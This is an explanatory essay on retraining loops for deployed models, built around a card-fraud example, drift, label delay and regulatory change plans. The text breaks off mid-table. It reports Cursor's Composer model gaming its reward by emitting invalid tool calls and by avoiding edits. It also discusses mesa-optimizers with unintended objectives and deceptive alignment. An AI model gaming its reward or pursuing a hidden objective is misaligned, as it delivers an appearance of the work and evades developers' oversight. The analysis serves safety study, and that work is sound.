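# Retraining pipelines as a way to keep deployed AI models fixed

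## Why a deployed model might need to adapt, and the retraining reply

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal numbers, called weights, are set by training on many examples. Most organisations that use such models train them first and then use them with the weights frozen. The deployed model is the version currently making decisions on live inputs. Conditions keep changing after the training data end, so either the model has to adjust itself while in use or a retraining loop has to update it. In a retraining loop, people and software monitor the deployed model, collect new labelled examples, train a new version, test it and release it in place of the old one. The choice matters to AI safety because of a worry that models which adapt on their own may acquire objectives that nobody gave them.

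Suppose a bank trains a card-fraud model in January. The model scores each payment using features such as the amount, the type of merchant, the age of the account, and whether the customer has used the device before. The bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. In March, fraudsters start making small gift-card purchases from newly registered devices. Nearly all such purchases were honest in January, so the model scores them low and the bank lets them through. The model works as it did at release, but it was fitted to January's payments, and the payments have since changed.

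### Concept drift and input drift

A payment has features x and a correct answer y, fraudulent or honest. P(x) describes how often each kind of payment occurs. P(y|x) is the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent, which the model tries to estimate. Input drift, also called covariate shift or virtual drift, is a change over time in P(x) alone. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), though usage varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of x and y, and "real drift" for a change in P(y|x).

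Bayes' theorem connects the quantities:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a change in the overall fraud rate, P(y), or in what fraud looks like, P(x|y), can change the probability of fraud given the inputs, P(y|x). In an invented example, customers made 10,000 gift-card purchases from new devices in January, and 20 of them, or 0.2%, were fraudulent. In March, honest customers made as many as before, but fraudsters made 500. The correct probability rose more than twentyfold, to just under 5%, while the model still put it at 0.2%. The number of such purchases grew by less than 5%, so somebody who looked only at the inputs might see nothing odd.

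The cause of a change does not determine which kind of drift it is. In its card fraud example, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. That seems too simple, because new tactics can cause either kind. Fraudsters who imitate honest purchases change P(y|x), as in the figures above. Fraudsters who switch to a kind of payment that no customer had made before mainly extend the range of x, which *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls expansionary virtual drift. This may meet the definition of input drift, but the model has no examples from the new region, so its scores there are little better than guesses. Both kinds of drift can happen together, and in fraud they probably often do.

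The distinction matters because the two kinds of drift call for different responses. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared several policies on artificial data streams of 20,000 examples, each with one change halfway through. On a stream where the labelling rule changed, a model that was never updated had an accuracy of 0.604, while retraining after each alarm brought accuracy to 0.862. On a stream where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) likewise recommends retraining when P(y|x) changes and considering leaving the model alone when only P(x) changes. Leaving it alone is less safe when the new inputs fall outside the range of the training data.

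Some drift is unintended, and some is caused by attackers. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes anti-fraud work from inside the travel company Booking.com. It separates natural drift, where genuine users change their behaviour, from adversarial drift, where fraudsters change theirs in response to the anti-fraud department's actions. It adds that upstream models can also cause drift, because when several systems make decisions at different stages of an account's life, the earlier ones affect what reaches the later ones. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) mentions seasons, a source of natural drift, alongside fraudsters' changing techniques. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes fraudsters as constantly testing the detection system.

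This second distinction may matter more than the first for a retraining loop. Holiday shoppers do not change their behavior in response to the bank's threshold, so a model retrained to fit December shopping will work until shopping habits change again. But a release that closes the gift-card gap gives fraudsters a reason to look for another, so retraining helps cause the drift it must then correct.

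### Fixed heuristics and learned optimizers

The January model is very likely a fixed heuristic, meaning a learned input-output rule that does no search or learning while in use. It can still respond to events. For example, if one of its features is the number of payments from the same device in the past hour, the score will rise during a burst of payments, but the model learned that response during training.

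A learned optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for good actions according to some internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for such a model. Whether a model qualifies depends on the computation inside it, so good results alone do not show that it is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. For a neural network, the training process, which the paper calls the base optimizer, takes the designer's place. The trained network may be like the bottle cap, or it may be a second optimizer.

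Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might produce an optimizer by considering when the work of finding good actions gets done. It can happen during training, which then leaves behind a set of finely tuned rules, or during use. Rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, but the best chess and Go programs they knew of in 2019 ran an explicit tree search during play. They attribute this to how many different positions a game can branch into. A program that searches during play has to find a good move only for the current position, rather than store rules that are good for every position that might come up.

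A learned optimizer can work out an action for an unfamiliar case as soon as the case arises, whereas the training process "can only change the mesa-optimizer's policy by modifying it ex-post", or after the fact. The more varied and novel the inputs, the more a model gains by optimizing for itself, a claim that "Risks from Learned Optimization" also puts in a toy mathematical model. Training selects for performance and is mostly indifferent to the computation that produces it, so developers could end up with a learned optimizer without having wanted one. In the bank's case, such a system might reason on the first day of March about how a thief turns a stolen card into cash, and block the gift-card purchases before anyone has reported them, while the fixed heuristic has to wait for the next release. The system would be using run-time adaptation, an adjustment inside the model while it is in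 use, with no change of weights.

This is a safety matter because programmers choose the objective used to grade the model in training, but not the internal objective that a learned optimizer ends up with. Training grades outputs, so any internal objective that yields good outputs on the training data will pass. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and its behavior in the training mazes would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second objective would skillfully navigate to the red objects.

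The red-door case shows a problem with relying on models to cope with novelty by themselves. A learned optimizer is useful because it can handle unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs are also where its objective is most likely to diverge from the intended one. A fixed heuristic also fails on such inputs, sometimes badly, but it does not plan towards a different goal.

Hubinger and colleagues described their analysis as speculative. They thought many models of 2019, which took far more computation to train than to run, would favour tuned heuristics, and they expected narrow tasks to make learned optimizers less likely. A card-fraud classifier has a narrow task and returns one number, so it is unlikely to contain a learned optimizer. Fraud is still a hard test of whether a loop outside the model can do the adapting, because people deliberately change the classifier's inputs.

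### Drexler's separation of learning from competence

The retraining reply is that a capable system does not have to learn while it works. The fullest statement of this view is in Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler argues that discussions of machine intelligence conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because of how well she learns and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence are closely linked in people, but software developers routinely separate them, and whatever version they release "can be a fixed, stable software object".

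Drexler uses reinforcement learning to illustrate that learning can be separate from performing a task, even when an agent is trained by rewarding good outcomes. The rewards shape the agent's behaviour during training, and the finished agent works without them. Large language models arguably take the separation further, since they learn most of what they know from text before they carry out any task. For Drexler, this matters for control because someone who assumes that competence requires continuous learning will also assume that a competent system must keep changing, which makes it harder to predict.

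Drexler proposes that learning happen centrally, using experience pooled from many copies of the system. His main example is self-driving cars. If N cars send their records to one development centre, the centre gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. The developers can test an upgraded version for common errors before releasing it, and issue further updates when rare errors turn up. He adds that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, any particular agent has at most a 1/N chance of being the one to encounter it.

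That bound depends heavily on the word "promptly", and it suits accidental errors better than errors people can exploit. A child who chases a ball into the road is not reacting to another car's failure to brake last week, but a fraudster who gets one gift-card purchase through will try again the same afternoon. All copies of the deployed model have the same weights, so a trick that works on one works on all of them until the next release. Pooling has a real advantage over a system in which each copy learns alone, because the first victim's report can protect everyone else, but only once the new version is out.

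Drexler still separates training from deployment in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He writes that a frozen model "performs without modifying itself" and that developers can continue to train models before deploying them wherever this is useful. Some developers may not find it useful, and some companies are now building models meant to keep learning after deployment. Drexler also grants that real risks remain, including distributional shift, where live inputs differ from the training data, and deceptive alignment, where a learned optimizer behaves well in training for the sake of some other objective. He regards these as engineering and governance problems, not as consequences of capability itself.

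### Four premises

In the bank example, the reply is that staff and software can adapt in March, so the model does not need to. Drexler does not break the argument into premises, but it needs at least four, and evidence can support or weaken each one.

1. Someone, or some monitor, notices the drift in time. This is harder for concept drift than for input drift, because P(y|x) is not directly observable in live data. As *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* explains, a monitor has to infer the change from something else, typically the model's errors.

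2. Correct labels arrive in time. The gap between a decision and the arrival of its correct answer is the label delay, and it also limits the first premise, since nobody can count errors without labels. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 examples, his monitor detected concept drift exactly 1,000 examples later. Some labels never arrive: Tax and colleagues point out that when a system blocks a suspect payment, it also removes the later report that would have shown whether the suspicion was right.

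3. A retrained model restores performance. It did in Oda's experiment, where the rule changed once and then held still. Fraudsters may have moved on by the time the new version is ready.

4. Little irreversible harm happens meanwhile. At 500 fraudulent gift-card purchases a month, a delay of six weeks lets about 750 of them through. The bank can refund those. It is less clear what would count as a refund for a system that controls machinery or handles secrets, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used the term "low stakes" for settings where no short run of bad decisions does lasting damage.

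Whether retraining happens in time depends on how the response time compares with how long a new pattern lasts and how fast it does damage. The response time runs from the first example of the pattern to the release of a model trained on it. Six weeks might be ample for a seasonal change in shopping and useless against a fraud that runs for a weekend.

If all four premises hold, the reply goes, the deployed model can stay a fixed heuristic. Each version has to cope only with the conditions that prevail until the next one, so there is less to gain from a model that works things out for itself. However, freezing the weights is not enough to make the model a fixed heuristic. A neural network with fixed weights could still carry out a search each time it runs, just as a chess program searches afresh in every position without its code changing. Hubinger and colleagues share Drexler's distinction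 between learning and functionality, and observe that a service produced by his development process could still be a mesa-optimizer. They also suggest that building many narrow services, as he proposes, might make that less likely.

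## The steps of a retraining loop and the time each takes

The bank's fraud model keeps making mistakes about gift cards until the bank replaces it with a version trained on the new fraud. This requires several steps, done one after another. The steps that run on computers finish in minutes or hours, but adding computers doesn't speed up the ones that require a cardholder to complain or a reviewer to sign off.

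### From a logged decision to a candidate model

The loop starts with logging. When the deployed model scores a payment, the bank's software writes a table row containing the features, the score, the model's version number and whether the bank blocked the payment, with a blank for the correct answer. This takes a fraction of a second, though copying the logs into the training database only once a night can add up to a day. The row has to hold the features as they stood when the model scored the payment. If an engineer looks up the account's age a week later, an account that was one day old at the time of the fraud will enter the training data as eight days old, and the next model will learn the wrong pattern.

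Labelling turns logged decisions into pairs of an input x and an outcome y. The time this takes is the label delay. An advertising system can record within minutes whether a user clicked. A bank usually has to wait much longer, until a cardholder notices a fraudulent payment and reports it.

Monitoring uses the live inputs, the scores and any labels that have arrived to produce charts and alarms. Its speed matters little under periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule. Triggered retraining starts only after an alarm, so the response time includes the time it takes to raise a confident alarm.

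An engineer or a script then chooses a training set and a separate test set from the labelled history. The choice is quick, but it affects how long training takes. Recent payments look more like today's, while older ones add more examples, which matters when fraud is rare. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud model Radar, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. Stripe increased Radar's training data tenfold, found that the model still improved significantly, and began work on a hundredfold increase. Radar's training time grows in proportion to the data, so on the same machines ten times the data would turn a two-hour run into a twenty-hour one.

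Training produces a candidate, a new set of weights that nobody uses yet. How long it takes depends on the amount of data, the design of the model and the number of machines. In mid-2022, Stripe redesigned Radar and cut its training time by over 85%, to less than two hours. The old version combined a neural network with XGBoost, a method that uses many decision trees, and the XGBoost part was hard to spread across machines. Deleting it without a replacement would have lowered recall, the share of frauds the model catches, by 1.5%, so the engineers built a neural network that could make up the loss.

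Operators can also train each model faster by giving it more machines, though this can reduce the number of models they train overall. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pool of machines that trains 100 models in four days. With five times as many machines on each model, a model takes one day, but the pool finishes 20 models a day instead of 25.

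### From a candidate to the deployed model

In offline tests, the operator runs the candidate on labelled examples held out from training and decides from the results whether to continue. The tests may take minutes to run, but the decision takes longer if a person has to read the results or find out why the candidate failed.

The test examples should be newer than the training examples, because the model will have to work on future payments. But if engineers hold back the newest week of labelled payments for testing, they keep the newest fraud out of the training set. They can train again on all the data after testing, but that roughly doubles the training time, and the exact weights that go live will not have been tested.

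The next step is shadow running, in which the candidate scores live payments alongside the deployed model but the bank acts only on the deployed model's scores. Faults such as a missing feature or a tripling of the payments the candidate would block show up within hours. Comparing accuracy takes much longer, because the bank needs labels for the shadow period and so has to wait through a second label delay. It also needs enough fraud to measure. At one fraud in 1,000 payments, it takes 200,000 payments to collect 200 frauds, and a catch rate of 80% measured on 200 frauds still has a standard error of almost three percentage points. A bank in a hurry will probably use shadow running to look for faults and rely on older labelled data for accuracy. Neither method shows how fraudsters will react to the candidate, because it has not blocked any payments yet.

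In a staged release, the operator gives the candidate model a small share of live decisions and then a larger one. The release takes the number of stages times the time the operator watches each. A day at 1% of payments and another at 10% adds two days to the response time, during which the old model still handles at least 90% of the gift-card frauds.

Rollback restores the previous version if the new one performs badly. The switch can take minutes if the operator kept the old weights and the software that supplies their inputs. Keeping each version fixed helps here, because the old model will behave as it did before. But noticing that a rollback is necessary can take much longer. The bank can see a surge in blocked payments within the hour, but it may not see a rise in missed fraud until the labels arrive. Rollback also brings back the old blind spot, because the restored model still scores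 the gift-card purchases low.

### The average response time

Let L be the label delay, P the interval between retrainings, and R the time to train, test and release a model. Suppose that the first fraudulent gift-card purchase happens at time 0. Its label arrives at time L. The next scheduled retraining might start at that moment or almost a whole interval later. If the start of the fraud has nothing to do with the bank's schedule, every wait between 0 and P is equally likely, so the average wait is P/2. The retraining then takes R. This gives:

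average response time = L + P/2 + R

With luck the response takes only L + R, and in the worst case it takes L + P + R. For a label delay of 7 days and an R of half a day, the figures are:

| Retraining schedule | P (days) | Average response (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 | 11 | 7.5 to 14.5 |
| Daily | 1 | 8 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Twice daily | 0.5 | 7.75 | 7.5 to 8 |

Moving from weekly to daily retraining saves three days, and moving from daily to twice daily saves six hours. Retraining even more often could save at most another six hours, because it doesn't shorten L + R, which is 7.5 days. Labels are now the bottleneck, and getting them one day sooner would save a full day on any of these schedules.

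The formula assumes that one labelled example is enough for the next model to learn the pattern, which is optimistic. Suppose the model needs 100 examples and the fraudsters make 500 purchases a month, or about 17 a day. The hundredth purchase comes about six days after the first, so the average response under daily retraining rises from 8 days to about 14. By then about 230 fraudulent purchases have gone through. A bigger attack would supply the examples sooner but would also cost more per day.

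The formula also assumes that one retraining finishes before the next is due. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated a case where it doesn't. The schedule called for retraining every 500 steps of a data stream, but training and deployment together took 520 steps, and the system could not start a new run while another was under way. It therefore skipped every other run and completed only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings. Because the old model kept serving in the meantime, Dasari advises operators to keep training and deployment time below the retraining interval.

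Accuracy fell less in Dasari's simulation than one might expect from the lost runs. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, going from low to high latency reduced the accuracy of periodic retraining by less than one percentage point if the rule changed once, and by 4.9 points if it kept switching back and forth. Dasari assumed that labels arrive immediately, so his results are of little use to a bank that waits a week for them.

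### Schedules that operators have published

Operators have described parts of their own loops, though they rarely give L, P and R together. The fullest list is from Facebook, and it is now history. Hazelwood and colleagues reported these schedules in 2018:

| Service | What it did | Retraining frequency | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ran specialised searches for videos, people, events and so on | Hourly | A few hours |
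| Sigma | Detected spam, payment anomalies and other abuse | More than once a day | A few hours |
| News Feed | Ranked posts | Daily | Many hours |
| Language Translation | Translated posts | Weekly | Days |
| Speech Recognition | Captioned videos | Weekly | Many hours |
| Lumos | Extracted information from images | "Multi-monthly" | Many hours |
| Facer | Recognised a user's friends in photos | After a set number of new photos | A few seconds |

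The few seconds given for Facer apply only to the small model fitted to each user. Facebook retrained the general face model underneath it far less often, after "many months" according to one passage of the paper and "every few years" according to another. Facebook retrained its search models at intervals shorter than the time needed to train them. Dasari's simulated system lost half its runs under that condition. Facebook presumably avoided such losses by overlapping the runs or by training the models for different kinds of search separately.

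Facebook also studied what would happen if losing a data centre kept it from retraining for a week, a month or six months. In advertising, a day-old model was already measurably worse than an hour-old one. Clicks probably supply labels fast enough to make hourly retraining worthwhile. The team that detected offensive content also retrained often because people kept looking for ways past its models, but each new version of the image model took days to train.

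Several articles describe parts of Stripe's retraining loop. *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, a company announcement about an earlier version of Radar reproduced by Finextra, mentions training and evaluating new models daily. *Railyard*, Stripe's article on its internal training system, describes a goal of automatically training hundreds of models a day. The later article on Radar gives a training time of under two hours but no release schedule, and presents faster training mainly as a way for engineers to run more experiments in a working day.

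Stripe's engineers also investigate past attacks, meet every week to discuss new fraud trends, and write new features aimed at particular attacks, work that no training run can replace. When a fraud can't be detected from the existing features, R has to include the time to think of and build a new feature, which may well be longer than two hours.

Some operators make incremental updates to their models between releases, changing the weights slightly after each labelled example or small batch. News Feed worked this way in 2018, with offline training followed by continuous online training. The fraud-detection company Sift did too. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, explains that online learning let Sift's models adjust to rapid shifts, but that the company still had to retrain often to capture the full structure of new fraud patterns. Incremental updates remove most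 of the wait for the next scheduled run, though the label delay remains. They also mean that the weights in use may differ from the ones tested before release.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published a step-by-step account of a retraining loop that takes only hours. The company first used the method for its code-completion model, Tab, and by March 2026 was applying it to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, as often as every five hours.

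Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, tests the new checkpoint, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

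Fast labels make this possible, because users usually react to a suggested edit within an hour. With L at one hour and both P and R at five, the formula gives an average response time of 8.5 hours. That is probably a little too high, since the five hours include collecting the data. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow down as models take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours.

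Cursor says it retrains quickly mainly to keep its training data matched to the current model, rather than to keep up with changing user behaviour. Training works better when the data come from the version being updated. The reward signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions, and a company with less traffic would have to collect data for longer.

Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. With the new training, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error.

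Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. In one case, the problem involved tool calls, the formatted instructions Composer has to issue to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. A failed task could bring a negative reward, but an invalid call brought none, so Composer came to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

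In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and there was no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain, whereas a simulated test would only record a higher score. The edit-rate case supports this, since the decline was visible in use. The tool-call case is less reassuring because Cursor's pipeline was discarding the examples that would have shown the problem, so users' annoyance at broken calls could not reach the training data. A five-hour cycle allows quick repairs, but a mistake in the reward can also affect several versions in a day.

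### Testing and approval as a floor under R

Cursor and the bank could both release sooner if they dropped their tests, but neither would know whether the new version was worse. Some testing time therefore has to stay in R however fast training becomes. Regulators may add to that time where a model can injure somebody or lose a lot of money.

US banks do not need a regulator's approval for each new fraud model, but regulators expect banks to check them. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers conventional machine-learning models such as fraud classifiers. Under the text of the guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, which means checking that it performs as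 expected and finding its limits. If there is an urgent business need, the bank may use the model before validation is complete. Sound practice is then to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

A sudden wave of gift-card fraud looks like an urgent need of this kind. It is less clear how much checking an ordinary nightly retraining needs. Under the guidance, the timing of validation can vary with the frequency and scope of model changes, and the bank decides the details. The guidance is also not enforceable, although regulators may still act against a bank if its poor management of model risk amounts to unsafe practice. Each bank therefore largely sets its own minimum for R.

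The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use them. For now, the guidance is more specific for the narrow classifiers that are least likely to contain a learned optimizer than for the general systems that might contain one.

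Regulatory review can raise the minimum response time for medical devices. A manufacturer may need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a device, and some later changes need a further submission. Suppose each review took 90 days (an invented figure). With a label delay of 7 days, daily retraining and half a day for training and testing, the average response time would rise from 8 days to 98. Faster training would barely change that total, and in practice a manufacturer would stop retraining daily because it could not release the results.

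### Approving a range of changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer release planned changes to a device without a new FDA submission for each one. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan may cover automatic as well as manual updates, and updates for a single hospital or patient as well as for every device. The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly and stay within the device's intended use, or make a new submission.

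The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A provider can avoid this by defining future changes at the initial assessment and recording them in the technical documentation. Otherwise, an update to a system that keeps learning after release could require a new assessment.

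The argument for approving a plan of changes in advance is that delay also does harm. In joint principles, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts acknowledge that premarket review may not keep up with machine-learning development. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without such plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. If a deployed model starts missing a disease in a new group of patients, it keeps missing it while the new version is under review. With a plan, the outside review takes place before a repair is needed, though the manufacturer's own validation remains part of R.

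The objection is that the regulator approves models whose weights do not exist yet, having examined only the first version and a procedure for producing others. The authorised plan for Clarius OB AI, described in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, gives an idea of how different a later version could be. The software estimates the age, weight and growth of a fetus from ultrasound measurements, and the plan allows four modifications, including changes to the model's architecture and training. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm which keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, casting doubt on its safety and continued effectiveness.

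A strict procedure can answer part of the objection. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an authorised plan for retraining Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software clears). The developers evaluated it on a locked test set, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Before deploying it, they also had to confirm that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

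Keeping the original targets prevents small losses from adding up over several releases and pushing performance below them. If a plan required only that each version be no more than two percentage points worse than the last, five releases in a row could each pass and together lose ten points.

A locked test set covers only the conditions that existed when it was collected. It has no images from a hospital's new scanner, and a test set from January would have no examples of March's gift-card fraud. A retrained model can therefore pass the test and still fail on the inputs that prompted the retraining. The developers can add recent examples, but they then have to wait for labels, and the plan has to allow the test set to change.

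The manufacturer also has to decide how broadly to write the plan. The AI Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A plan that permits "retraining on new data" would cover almost anything. A plan that lists exact features and data sources gives reviewers something definite to assess, but it excludes any change the manufacturer did not foresee. Such a narrow plan may be acceptable for a scanner upgrade that the hospital announces months ahead. It suits attacks less well, because the attacker chooses what changes, and a defence that needs a new kind of input could fall outside the plan and have to wait for a full review.

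## Late and selective labels in card fraud

The response-time formula used a label delay of seven days for every payment. In practice, the delay varies, and some payments never get a label. Whether and when a payment gets a label depends on what happens after the model scores it, which depends partly on the score.

### What happens to a payment after scoring

Suppose somebody uses a stolen card to buy an $80 gift card on a newly registered device. If the model gives the purchase a high fraud score, the bank blocks it and may never learn whether the buyer was a thief or an honest customer with a new phone. Fixed rules can have the same effect. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system, modelled on one that a payment company uses every day, in which investigators write if-then rules that reject some payments before the classifier scores them.

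If the bank approves the purchase but still ranks it among the riskiest of the day, it raises an alert. An investigator calls the cardholder and records the purchase as fraudulent or genuine. If it is fraudulent, the investigator blocks the card and checks its other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels.

The January model scores gift-card purchases low, so this one probably raises no alert. Its label then has to come from the cardholder, who may notice the purchase that evening or only when the monthly statement arrives. The cardholder's bank may also start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's side, within deadlines set by the card networks. A merchant may not learn of the fraud until then, well after the cardholder's bank does.

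The cardholder may also never notice a fraudulent payment. After a fixed period without a complaint, the bank records the payment as genuine and adds it to the training data. This label is nearly always right, because nearly all payments are genuine, but each unreported fraud becomes an example that trains the next model to let such purchases through.

| Path | Label | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
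| A rule or the model blocks the payment | Usually none | May never arrive |
| An investigator checks an alert | Fraudulent or genuine | Minutes to several days |
| The cardholder reports the payment | Fraudulent | Days to weeks |
| The cardholder's bank starts a chargeback | Fraudulent | Weeks to months |
| Nobody reports the payment | Genuine by default | A fixed period, such as a week or a month |

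Genuine payments can also be labelled as fraud when cardholders dispute them, by mistake or on purpose. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a preprint from Mastercard, treats a correct fraud label as the result of four steps: the bank authorises the payment, somebody reports the fraud, the report has time to arrive, and the label is recorded correctly. If any step fails, the fraud is either missing from the training data or mislabelled.

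### How long labels take

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long a live system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The system blocked about 1% of compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. The paper describes the company that supplied the data only as a world leader in payments, though one of the authors worked at the payment company Worldline.

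These figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered, since those cards have no blocking date. They also count cards rather than payments. A label may reach the training data some time after the company blocks the card, and Nguyen and colleagues mention that cardholders sometimes report frauds weeks later. The delay that matters for retraining is therefore probably somewhat longer than the one they measured.

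Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of the defrauded cards had at least one further payment and about 70% had at least three, some of them presumably by the cardholder. Nguyen and colleagues used these later payments to score the earlier ones again. A first payment abroad looks less suspicious once others follow in the same country, while a quick series of purchases may point to a thief. On a dataset of over 30 million payments, a neural network that used the payments before and after each payment detected fraud better than one that used only earlier payments. A new score can move a card up the investigators' queue, which shortens the delay for that card without retraining the model.

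Some labels arrive early, so the bank may be able to respond faster than it would with a fixed seven-day delay. With that delay and about 17 gift-card frauds a day, it had 100 labelled examples on day 13. If instead 30% of labels arrive within a day and the share rises steadily to 90% by the ninth day, roughly in line with the card figures, the bank has 100 labels after about ten days. The average response time under daily retraining then falls from 14 days to 11.

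That is probably too optimistic for a new fraud. Many of the quickest labels presumably come from alerts, which flag frauds that the existing system already scores high. Gift-card frauds score low and aren't labeled until cardholders report them, so their labels are likely to arrive later than average.

Other sources give much longer delays. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, 2025) cites a wait of one to six months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 30 to 180 days, without supporting data. The estimates differ partly in what they count. Investigators can block most compromised cards within ten days, but disputes over some of the payments continue for months. A lack of complaints about the remaining payments is good evidence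 that they were genuine only after those months have passed.

The bank must decide how long to wait for labels. If the card figures are any guide, treating every unreported payment as genuine after one day would mislabel about 70% of frauds in the training data. If the bank waits four months, nearly all the labels are right, but the newest training data is four months old. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) studies the bias and variance that delayed labels bring to a related task, predicting which online payments will end in nonpayment.

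The harm from delayed labels depends on how quickly the fraud changes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* divides the label delay by the time a new pattern takes to replace the old one. At a ratio of 0.25, a label arrives before the replacement is complete. At 1, the labels reflect a mixture of old and new, and at 2, the old pattern has disappeared before its labels arrive. With a seven-day delay, those ratios correspond to changes over 28 days, seven days and three and a half days. If the change is instantaneous, any delay is unsafe by this measure. A burst of card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers, may end before the bank has any labels.

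Lenders wait even longer for labels. Solozobov puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months, the time a loan takes to mature. With L at 12 months, even daily retraining gives an average response time of a year. An early default gives the lender an early label, but the lender can't be sure a loan was good until it is repaid. Lenders also never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, just as the bank learns little about the payments it blocks. Card fraud therefore suits retraining better than consumer credit does, although borrowers' behaviour probably changes more slowly than fraudsters' does.

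### Separate classifiers for fresh and delayed labels

On any given day, a bank has a few labels from its investigators that are days old and many older labels. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, found that training two classifiers, one on each group, and combining their scores works better than training one model on all the labels.

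The study used real payments by European cardholders and assumed that investigators could check the 100 riskiest payments each day. The labels for all other payments arrived after seven days, and payments that nobody had reported as fraudulent counted as genuine. The larger of the two datasets, from September 2013 to January 2014, had about 160,000 payments a day, roughly 304 of them fraudulent. Even if all 100 checked payments had been fraudulent, investigators would have caught only about a third of the day's frauds.

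Each day, the researchers trained one classifier, F, on the last seven days of investigators' labels, 700 in all. They trained another, D, on 16 days of delayed labels. Both were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers then averaged the two estimates of the probability that a payment x was fraudulent:

P(fraud|x) = [P_F(fraud|x) + P_D(fraud|x)] / 2

The 100 payments with the highest averages became that day's alerts. The measure of success was alert precision, the share of alerts that turned out to be fraudulent. Fraud departments care about this measure because investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are false.

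| Training method | Alert precision, 2013–14 data | Alert precision, 2014 data |
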